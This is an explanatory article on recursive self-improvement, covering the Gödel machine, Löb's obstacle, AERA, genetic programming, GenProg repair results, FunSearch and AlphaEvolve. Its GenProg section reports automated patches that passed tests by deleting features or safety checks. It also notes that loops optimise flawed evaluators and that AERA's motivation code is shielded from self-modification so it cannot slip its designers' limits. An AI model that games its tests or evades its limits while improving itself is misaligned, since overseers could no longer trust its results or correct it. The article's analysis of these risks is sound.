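# Recursive self-improvement and genetic correction: how an AI system might redesign its own cognition

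## What does it mean for an AI system to redesign its own cognition?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself in ways that also make it better at producing further improvements. A system can attempt this in two broad ways. It can reason about its own design to work out which changes should help, or it can make altered copies of itself, test them and build on the best ones. "Genetic correction" is a name for the second way. "Cognition" here means the functions a system uses on a problem, such as remembering, planning, searching for a solution and checking the result. In software, these functions consist of code and numbers, which a program can in principle edit.

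### The basic loop

In each cycle of the loop, the system assesses how well it performs, proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version, and keeps or discards it. The next cycle starts from whichever version was kept.

Most current attempts start from a language model, a neural network that produces text. The network's weights, a very large collection of numbers, determine what output follows from a given input. During training, a program gives the network examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers normally freeze the weights afterwards. Because a model on its own only turns text into more text, they surround it with a scaffold, ordinary code that gives the model tools, a memory and a working procedure. A model running inside such a scaffold is called an agent. Developers measure an agent's performance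 with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

A hypothetical agent repairs faulty computer programs and solves 40 of the 100 tasks on its benchmark. In the first round, it reviews the records of its 60 failures and finds that many of its repairs fixed one fault and caused another. It then adds a step to its own scaffold to run the program's existing tests before submitting a repair, and to revise the repair if any fail. The changed agent solves 52 tasks, so the loop keeps the change.

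The changed agent carries out the second round. Many of the remaining failures involve long files, because the tool for viewing files shows only the first few hundred lines. The agent writes a better viewer, and its first draft contains a bug. Because the agent now runs tests before it submits anything, it finds the bug and fixes it, and the score rises to 58. The original agent would have installed the broken viewer, the score would have dropped, and the loop would have thrown away a good idea. A change made for the sake of repairing other people's programs also improved the agent's work on itself, and that feedback is what the word "recursive" refers to. (Six extra tasks in a hundred could be partly luck. A careful loop would repeat the test before keeping the viewer.)

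The evaluator is whatever decides which changes survive, in this case the benchmark. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a process in which a system helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, and an evaluator determines what "better" means. If the benchmark rewards the wrong thing, the loop will optimize for it just as thoroughly.

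### What a system can change

The agent in the example changed only its scaffold. Other changes go less deep or much deeper.

| What changes | What happens | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The model drafts a reply, criticises it and rewrites it | Until the task ends |
| Stored memory | The system saves notes, worked examples or skills for later use | Until something deletes them |
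| The scaffold | The system edits its instructions, tools or working procedure | Through every later run |
| The weights | Further training alters the network, sometimes on data the system produced itself | For one session or permanently, depending on the method |
| The architecture and training recipe | The system alters the layout of the network, the learning method or the choice of data | Through every network trained from the new design |
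| A successor | The system helps to design or train a new model | Through the successor and whatever it helps to build |

The first row differs from the others because it leaves the system unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods by whether they change the system's state. A model that tries a problem ten times and picks the most common answer may well do better on that problem, but it is the same model afterwards, whereas a model that updates its memory or weights keeps the change. The survey notes that this distinction is not strict, because a system can also learn from the extra attempts by treating the answer most of them agree on as correct and training on it.

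Changes to the scaffold are the easiest lasting changes to make and to see, because a scaffold is mostly readable text and an agent that can edit files can edit its own. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. But these edits don't change the underlying model, so they mostly help it use abilities it already has. Changing the weights can alter those abilities, and changing the architecture or training recipe can alter how readily a network acquires abilities. Testing a new architecture or recipe requires training a network with it, which takes weeks or months for the largest models, so improvement loops that make such changes are much slower than those that edit a scaffold.

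### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

How deep a change goes is a separate question from whether it counts as recursive. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

The lowest level is self-modification, in which a program changes itself, whether or not the change improves anything. For example, some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection while still doing what they did before.

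Self-improvement is the middle level. The program gets better at its task, usually by tuning itself against a known measure of success. Gains come quickly at first, then slow as the easy ones run out. The method of improving stays the same throughout, and often one component optimises another.

The highest level is recursive self-improvement, where the system also "gets better at getting better". Each version must be better than the last at improving later versions, and the process can replace the original algorithm with a quite different one several times.

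Yampolskiy illustrates the gap with a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Some compilers also rearrange the code so that it runs faster. Suppose someone feeds such a compiler its own source code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second a further 3%, for a total of about 24%, and after a few more passes the gain falls to zero. Although the compiler is improving its own code, the faster version uses the same methods as the slower one, so it finishes the next pass sooner but finds nothing that its predecessor would have missed. To count as recursive, the process would have to produce a compiler that discovers new ways of speeding up code and then uses them to discover more.

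Adding hardware doesn't count as redesigning cognition, for a similar reason. A system that buys more memory does more of what it already did, but engineering a faster kind of memory might count.

Yampolskiy's top level is true recursive self-improvement, which he describes as in theory exempt from diminishing returns, with gains that grow over time. This description does not separate how skilled the system is at finding improvements from how hard the remaining improvements are to find. A system could become steadily more skilled and still gain less each round because it had already made the easy improvements. The definition at the start of this section requires only that the skill grow. The program-repairing agent meets that definition, in a very small way, after two rounds, but those rounds do not imply that a tenth would go as well.

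Chen and colleagues instead distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed standard outside the system. Nearly all the papers in their survey are of the bounded kind. The agent in the example also counts as bounded because its benchmark never changed, even though it got better at improving itself. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement exists yet, because they define it differently. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

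### Genetic correction

"Genetic correction" has no settled definition in AI research. A workable one is the repair or improvement of a system's own design by making altered copies (variants), testing them and passing on the ones that do better. A variant's lineage is the chain of versions that leads to it from the original system.

The comparison with biology is based on the difference between treating an individual and changing what it passes on. When a model corrects a mistake in one answer, the correction helps only with that answer, whereas a correction to the system's code, architecture or training recipe reaches every later version built from them. These are the instructions that specify the system, so by analogy they are its genotype.

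The nearest established term is "genetic RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop beyond human level. They distinguish three mechanisms and match each to a process in human evolution.

Genetic RSI improves AI systems by changing their code and blueprints, including hardware designs. These instructions affect how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and how efficiently it turns data and computing power into ability.

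Memetic RSI corresponds to human culture and works through accumulated data. Anything that saves effort later can contribute, such as a proof, a software tool, a stored note or a long piece of reasoning. Developers can also train the next model on this material. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself, while its design stayed fixed.

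Cooperative recursive self-improvement works through division of labour. Specialists waste less effort, and the group can use the effort this saves to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, however good his library. They are unsure how much this will matter for AI, since groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel and specialise only superficially.

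Culture and cooperation drove most of the recent improvement in human abilities, because genes change slowly and people could not edit them. AI systems can have quick and precise access to their own code. Genewein and colleagues therefore infer that the genetic route, which for an AI system means changing that code, could matter much more for AI than it has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. This is an argument from analogy about what is possible, and it does not establish that useful changes to the code will be easy to find.

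Genetic RSI and genetic correction overlap, but genetic RSI refers only to what changes, which is the design, while genetic correction also specifies that the change comes about through variation, testing and inheritance. A system that worked out a better learning algorithm by pure reasoning and installed it would be an instance of genetic RSI but not of genetic correction. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, is an example of this kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code and tests the results, is close to genetic correction.

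Yampolskiy places genetic algorithms, the classic software for variation and selection, at his middle level, but genetic correction can still be recursive if the process that makes and tests variants can also vary. A lineage can then inherit better ways of producing the next generation. If selection acts only on the part of the system that performs the task, the process that makes and tests variants stays the same.

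### Where the idea came from

Turing (1950), in the essay that introduced the imitation game, proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first attempt to work, so an experimenter would have to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because the experimenter need not wait for random mutations and, after tracing the cause of a weakness, could probably think of a change to fix it. This early proposal therefore included both reasoned redesign and selection by trial.

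In Turing's scheme, a human makes the changes and judges them. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed that the machine do the designing. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine as capable as a young Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He gave a better-known version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). An "ultraintelligent" machine would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that later became central to arguments about the risks of AI.

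Research on artificial life, the attempt to build systems that behave like living things, revived the biological comparison. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms would evolve extremely fast because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. They called this a Lamarckian component, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire during life. Animals do not pass on their training this way, but software can, because a copy of a trained network keeps everything the original learned.

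Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry describes as an artificial general intelligence that serves as the starting point for recursive self-improvement. The term changed the practical goal from building a superhuman system to building one good enough to begin improving itself. But Hall pointed out in 2007 that even if humans can build a machine that equals them, and that machine can build another equal, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

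### What counts as the "self"

Yampolskiy argued that after several rounds of deep change, most of a self-improving system's original code may be gone, which makes it unclear what has stayed the same while improving. He suggested that such a system could be described as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, rather than as improving itself. Genewein and colleagues attach no philosophical meaning to "self" and use it only to mean that the process of improvement acts on itself.

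On that reading, the self can be a whole research process that includes people. Yampolskiy called mixed arrangements of humans and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, and reserved "direct" for a system that makes all the changes itself. He doubted that ordinary AI research counted as self-improvement, because the scientists doing it remained unenhanced however good their software became. That doubt weakens as models take over more of the research. If a laboratory uses each model to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next, the part of the process that makes the improvements gets better, even though no model edits its own weights. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops of this kind, with humans still involved, are arguably running already. Their examples include automated searches for better network architectures and the use of AI in chip design.

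Self-improvement loops differ in how much they still depend on people. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which an automatic signal evaluates the changes while people audit the results, and closed loops that run without human review. Most of the work they survey falls in the second group.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further, treating the loop rather than the model as the unit of progress. On this view, the useful question is how easily someone can set up a working loop in a field that has never had one. Its evidence is a comparison of 22 fields, in which the presence of a loop depended on whether a machine could check the results, not on how good models already were at the work. The paper limits the claim to settings where people can list the possible situations in advance.

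## Can a system prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

A mathematical proof would be the strictest check on a self-modification, because it can cover every situation its assumptions allow, including later changes the modified system makes, while a benchmark covers only the tasks it includes. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program that relies on such proofs, and the difficulties with this approach help explain why most later systems rely on tests.

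### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named the program after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

The software starts with two parts that run in parallel. The problem solver takes inputs from the environment and produces outputs. It can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for proofs that some rewrite of the software would help.

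To define "help", the designer supplies a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to the machine's situation. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the full contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time step t, and T is the last step. E is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Because the machine's lifetime is finite, time spent searching for proofs leaves less time for earning reward.

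Every proof starts from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. They describe:

- **The hardware.** These axioms state how each instruction changes the memory.
- **The code.** The machine holds a full description of its own initial software. This is not circular, since it is possible to write a program that prints its own source code.
- **The environment.** The designer can assume that the environment is completely predictable, or only that it follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set.
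- **The utility.** These axioms state which inputs count as rewards, what each operation costs, and how rewards and costs combine into the overall goal.

The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. It then works as follows.

1. The proof searcher runs a short program that writes out a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. This program can extend the proof only in permitted ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, so it cannot produce an invalid proof.
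2. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem". This is a statement that, at a specified time shortly ahead, u(switch to the rewrite) > u(keep the current software).
3. If it is, and there is still time to act, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. Even the utility function is open to change, but only if the machine proves that the change is useful by its current utility function.
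4. If it is not, the search continues.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. Suppose a rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install and saves about 500,000 by halving the running time of a subroutine that would otherwise use a million steps over the rest of the machine's life. If spare steps are worth having, the machine can prove that it should switch without calculating how much reward it will eventually receive.

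### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main theorem applies to any utility function that a designer can state formally, provided the axioms do not lead to a contradiction. Under the theorem, whenever the machine carries out a rewrite because it has proved a target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different rewrite.

If the machine keeps its current software, that software will keep searching, so the value of keeping it already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. If waiting were better, the inequality in the target theorem would be false. The machine therefore never takes a small gain now when waiting for a larger one would be worth more. The value of switching likewise includes the value of every further rewrite the new software will make, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof that it has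 become better at improving itself.

The axioms can be consistent and still be false. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and would then install it.

"Optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. The theorem compares switching now with waiting for this searcher to find another rewrite, given these axioms and this hardware. It does not imply that the machine will reach the best possible program, or that it will ever find a rewrite. Nor does the machine need to become more intelligent. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and lose its ability to improve itself.

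### Improvements without a usable proof

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A rewrite may therefore be useful even though the machine's axioms cannot prove it, and the machine will not make that rewrite no matter how much computing power it has. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, and notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) presents a related result, that no procedure can decide, for every program and every change, whether the change is an improvement.

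These results concern all programs at once, so they still allow proofs about particular programs, which engineers regularly produce. Schmidhuber describes an easy case. A machine starts with a very general problem solver that needs a long set-up phase, in an environment where pressing a lever always earns a reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

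Even where a proof exists, finding it can take too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries many proof-writing programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. If there are K possible instructions, a program of length L gets roughly 1/K^L of the total time. He proves that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the right program would take alone, however hard the problem is. But with ten possible instructions and a program twenty instructions long, that constant is about 10^20. Even if the program needs only 1,000 steps, the search could take about 10^23 steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second.

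Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher to remove such delays, and that designers can supply useful theorems at the start. But the first such rewrite also needs a proof, and he left open which theorems to supply.

He also argues that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much about it either. That is fair if humans also rely on proof, but engineers often adopt a change because they tried it and it worked. A system that makes only changes it can prove useful will miss many improvements that an engineer would find and keep.

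### Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

Even if finding proofs takes little computation, another difficulty remains. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered an agent that acts only after proving that the action is good by its own goals. They asked whether such an agent could approve a successor that follows the same rule. If it can, the design "tiles", repeating from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor.

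A parent cannot check each of its successor's actions in advance, because the point of building a more capable successor is that it will think of things the parent did not. The parent therefore needs a general argument that the successor acts only on proofs, and that whatever it proves is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks the second half of that argument. Let T be the axioms and rules of inference that both agents use, and write □P for "T proves P". For any T that can express arithmetic and reason about its own proofs:

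If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Let G(b) mean "action b is good".

1. The successor acts only on proofs, so if it does b, then □G(b).
2. The parent wants to prove that if the successor does b, then G(b).
3. To get from the first line to the second, it needs □G(b) → G(b).
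4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T also proves G(b).

The parent must again prove separately that each action is good, which requires foresight it lacks. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* entry calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle. The successor may be entirely reliable even though the parent cannot prove it from the axioms they share.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. A mathematician studying the machine can assume this, but the machine, if consistent, cannot prove it from those axioms. This matters most when the machine rewrites its proof searcher, because proving that a faster searcher is worth having would generally require proving that the rewrites the new searcher approves will be good. To guard against destructive later changes, Schmidhuber requires the first change to be provably useful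 with all later ones taken into account. Löb's theorem makes that requirement hard to meet in just the cases where improvement would be recursive.

### Ways round the obstacle

The parent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, because a stronger system of axioms can prove that a weaker one is reliable. That successor must then give its own successor still weaker axioms. If the original agent's axioms can be weakened this way only 100 times, the line ends after 100 generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

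Another option is to keep the axioms and the proof checker fixed and let the system rewrite everything else. The system then never has to justify the fixed part, because the designers vouch for it, but it can never improve that part either.

A third approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines this idea for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

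Their first result is about an agent that works out its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. They assume that its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it arrives at that behaviour. Such an agent gains nothing from modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent cannot work out everything in advance, and an agent that makes only one calculation has no later decisions to trust.

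Their second result concerns an agent that chooses each response only when it is needed, so its choices can conflict. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects that it pressed red the first time, it will press red again, although green twice would have paid more. An agent prone to such failures has a good reason to modify itself, so the proof has to assume that they don't occur. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. They present all their results as sketches.

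These results also address a narrower problem than the Gödel machine does. They give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions, but they do not identify which changes would be improvements. If a system accepts changes that are only probably sound, the risk of error can also build up over a long series. If each of 1,000 rewrites independently has a 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 37%.

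### Bounded self-improvement

A system can also adopt a change first and judge it by its effects. Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried this in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm. The algorithm periodically checks whether the system has earned reward faster since each self-modification, and undoes any that was not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because a good track record does not prove that a change was the best available.

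He also co-wrote *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which presents a later design that dropped the aim of optimality. Its premise is that a physical system never has enough knowledge, time or computing power to behave optimally, so its designers can expect only its best effort. The architecture, AERA, starts with a "seed", a small amount of code from the designers, along with enough knowledge to begin interacting with the world. As it runs, it builds models of its environment and of its own operation, adds components as it learns, and discounts those that perform poorly. For example, a component that kept making wrong predictions would lose influence without anyone having to prove in advance that it was bad.

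Constraints on AERA's architecture provide some of the protection that a proof would. AERA cannot rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the part that manages its motivations, because changing them might let it escape the limits its designers set. Its mission and resources also limit it. "Bounded" here refers to these limits, not to the fixed evaluator in bounded self-refinement.

Nivel and colleagues built a prototype that learned by observation to hold real-time dialogue with people. This is evidence that the design can learn a complicated task, which is a much weaker claim than saying its improvements build on one another without limit. The approach also has weaknesses: a component with a good record can fail when conditions change, and any fault in the protected parts remains until a person fixes it.

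### What rewriting cannot add without outside information

Even if a system could be sure of making only good changes, there would be a limit to what those changes could achieve on their own. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, describes this limit using computability theory, which studies what programs can solve given unlimited time and memory.

Let A be a source of answers that the system can consult, such as a database. Some yes-or-no problems can be solved, for every input, by a program with access to A. Lu shows that a self-rewriting system with access to A can solve only those same problems, even if it also rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting, as long as a program with access to A could carry out each step of the process. A program with access to A that never changes its own code could simulate the whole history, from the original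 system through every rewrite to the final answer, so it could solve every problem the self-rewriting system solves.

Whatever A contains, the system cannot use it to decide whether an arbitrary program with access to A will ever stop running. To decide this, it would need another source of answers that no program could compute from A. A finite set of training data is not enough, because a programmer could have written the data into an ordinary program.

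A system may also need outside information for a simpler reason. Suppose a person privately chooses one of two goals, and everything the system can observe is the same in both cases. The system cannot use reasoning or rewrite itself to find out which goal the person chose, but one truthful message would be enough. After that, the system may need no further help.

Lu stresses that none of this limits how fast or how efficient a system can become. If the first version needs a century to solve a problem and the tenth needs a second, both count as able to solve it. An agent that keeps storing answers can keep increasing the range of questions it answers quickly, even if it never solves a problem outside the original solvable set. The result also does not imply that humans must take part in every improvement. AI research mostly consists of finding good answers in a limited time, so the theory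 does not rule out the improvements that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

### Why practical work moved from proof to testing

Zhang and colleagues find that current self-improving systems based on language models have replaced proof with statistical checks of performance. One reason is that a proof needs formal axioms for the goal and the environment. Nobody has such axioms for an agent that repairs other people's programs, because the axioms would have to describe the code its users will write and which repairs those users will consider good. A benchmark for such an agent needs only faulty programs and a rule for scoring the repairs.

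A second reason is that the Gödel machine reasons from a complete description of itself. A language-model agent can read its own scaffold, but much of its behaviour depends on the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have the full access to their own workings that formal self-improvement would require.

A system that relies on tests instead of proof has no guarantee that a change is an improvement. Lu gives an example with two rules for answering "yes" or "no" to a number written in binary. The first answers "yes" if exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and the second answers "yes" if the third digit from the right is 1. Both give the same answers for 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110), but they disagree about 1 (001). A system that had learned the wrong rule would therefore pass tests on 3, 5 and 6. If the tester knows in advance that the answer is "yes"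 exactly when an odd number of certain digits among the last three are 1, then testing 1, 2 and 4 is enough to determine the answer for every number. Lu also proves that no general method can extract this kind of advance knowledge from arbitrary programs.

Lu's experiments measured the trade-off using a learner that asked a teacher for answers until it met a rule for working alone. In the setting where the most informative questions came up least often, a rule that required certainty on every input let the learner stop asking in about 5% of 600 trials before the questions ran out. A rule that required strong statistical evidence of an error rate below 2% let it stop in about 91%, with an average error of roughly 0.3%. The statistical rule used about 950 answers per trial, compared with 47 for the certainty rule. When the learner knew from the start which questions it needed to ask to become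 certain, it reached certainty in every trial with an average of 12 answers.

These problems were small and artificial, and certainty was easy to reach because their structure was known and the teacher was perfectly reliable. Those conditions are rare in work on AI agents. Unlike proof, testing also doesn't require anyone to understand why a change works. A system can make changes almost blindly and keep the ones that score well, as genetic programming does with randomly altered programs.

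## How does genetic correction improve a system by trial and selection?

The usual software for genetic correction is an evolutionary algorithm. When it improves a program, researchers call the method genetic programming. Someone has to supply an evaluator, called a fitness function, and a way to make variants.

### One generation on a small program

Suppose some people need a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. They don't know the formula, but they know that 0°C is 32°F, 10°C is 50°F and 20°C is 68°F. Each candidate program has two instructions. The first multiplies the input by a number, and the second adds a number to the result.

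This example uses invented programs. The search starts with four random programs. To score each one, the algorithm runs it on the three known temperatures and adds up how far its answers are from the correct ones, so a lower score is better.

| Program | Instructions | Answers for 0, 10 and 20 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiply by 2, add 20 | 20, 40, 60 | 30 |
| B | Multiply by 1, add 30 | 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
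| C | Multiply by 3, add 10 | 10, 40, 70 | 34 |
| D | Multiply by 1, add 10 | 10, 20, 30 | 90 |

The algorithm then produces the next generation.

1. It selects A and B as parents because they have the smallest errors, and discards C and D.
2. It crosses the parents by exchanging their instructions. Child E gets A's multiplication and B's addition (multiply by 2, add 30), and its error is only 4. Child F gets the other two instructions (multiply by 1, add 20), and its error is 60.
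3. It mutates each child by changing one number at random. In E, the 2 becomes 1.9, which cuts the error to 3. In F, the 1 becomes 0.5, which raises the error to 75.
4. A, B, E and F form the new population, and the algorithm scores them and starts again. E will now be a parent, so its offspring can inherit the 1.9 and the 30, while F leaves no offspring.

The smallest error has fallen from 30 to 3 in one generation, though real searches rarely improve this quickly. Crossover produced most of the improvement because A happened to have nearly the right multiplier (it should be 1.8) and B nearly the right number to add (32).

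Genetic programming can usually also add, delete and rearrange instructions, so it can change a program's structure as well as its numbers. A search could therefore produce a program that just stores the three known answers. That program would have zero error, like the correct formula, but it would be useless at 15°C.

### Automatic bug repair

The most literal form of genetic correction is a search that repairs faulty software. An early example is GenProg, which used genetic programming to fix bugs in programs written in C. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried it on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code (*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*).

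GenProg needed at least one test that failed because of the bug, and other tests that passed and showed what the program should keep doing. Each variant was a patch, a list of edits to the original program. A mutation deleted a statement, inserted a copy of another statement from the program, or replaced a statement with such a copy. GenProg never wrote new code, because its designers expected that the program often already contained the code needed for the repair.

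Because the programs were large, GenProg concentrated its edits where the fault was likely to be. A statement that ran only in failing tests got a weight of 1, one that ran in both failing and passing tests got 0.1, and one that never ran got 0. For crossover, GenProg joined the edit lists of two parents and then dropped each edit with probability one half. A patch's score was the number of tests it passed, with the originally failing tests counting double. GenProg ran ten searches in parallel for each bug, with 40 patches per generation and at most ten generations.

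Le Goues and colleagues reported repairs for 55 of the 105 bugs. The computing cost $403 in total, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful search took 96 minutes on average. They compared two of the repairs closely with the human fixes but left a wider study of patch quality to future work.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found a correct patch for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 reported repairs, none of the patches gave the right outputs even on the tests that GenProg had used to accept them. Some of those tests checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error, not what it printed.

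Of the 110 patches that actually passed the tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting part of the program. If a feature crashes and few tests cover it, removing it is an easy way to make the failing test pass. Some patches also removed safety checks and opened new security holes. To show how little the evolutionary search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a program that could only remove functionality. Kali found correct patches for 3 bugs and test-passing patches for 27, compared with 2 and 18 for GenProg.

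Part of the problem was the benchmark, since 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did rather than faults. But when Qi and colleagues strengthened the tests and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly, it found no patches. They offered two explanations.

GenProg may have been unable to build the right patches. A later system with a larger set of possible edits could produce correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg's edits could produce only 3 of those patches.

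The other weakness is that the score gave the search almost no guidance. In the temperature example, a program with an error of 4 is closer to the goal than one with an error of 30. For most of the GenProg bugs, the unrepaired program already passed every test but one, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than no patch. Without partial credit, selection becomes little better than random guessing. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes both weaknesses and notes that other test-based repair methods also produce patches that pass the tests but break something else.

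GenProg is now mainly of historical interest. Its successors used more information than test results alone. Prophet, for example, used a large collection of human fixes to learn which patches tend to be correct, and it correctly repaired 14 of the same 105 bugs. Most automated repair now uses language models. An agent built on a language model can read the failing test and the surrounding code, then write new statements, whereas GenProg could only copy existing ones.

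### Letting a language model propose the mutations

Language models also changed how evolutionary search edits programs. A random edit to a working program usually breaks it or does nothing useful. A language model trained on large amounts of human code can read the parent program and propose an edit that a programmer might have made. The edit can be wrong, so the search still uses the evaluator.

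FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, showed that this combination could produce new mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The problem uses a grid in which each point has n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. The goal is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid.

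FunSearch searched for a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching for the set of points directly. Fixed code written by humans then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The function scores higher when the resulting set is larger. The first version gave every point the same priority, and the search improved it as follows.

1. FunSearch picks two functions from its database, favouring high-scoring and shorter ones.
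2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and adds the first line of a version 2 for the language model to complete.
3. The evaluator runs the new function. It discards any function that takes too long, uses too much memory or produces an invalid set.
4. The functions that remain go into the database with their scores, and can become parents.

Showing the model two parents works partly like crossover, because the model can combine their ideas or continue whatever made the second better than the first. FunSearch divides the database into separate populations, called islands, to stop one early success from taking over. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best functions from the others.

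After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Because it found a short program as well as the points, mathematicians could read how the set was built. In a related problem, they noticed that the evolved function treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and they used that symmetry to find better constructions than the first search had.

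AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, works on whole files of code. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that the user provides a program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes the function that scores the result. The prompts include earlier programs with their scores, and can also include equations, research papers or advice. The model returns a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and the code to replace it with. AlphaEvolve used a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

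AlphaEvolve can also use more computing for each evaluation than FunSearch could. A new program first faces easy tests and moves on to harder ones only if it does well, so most bad ideas use little computing. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity. The database also balances high scores against variety in features such as program length and complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. As a result, AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples instead of the millions FunSearch had needed, and it could use about 100 hours of computing to test a single program.

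Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in that setting. Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, including the training of the language model behind it.

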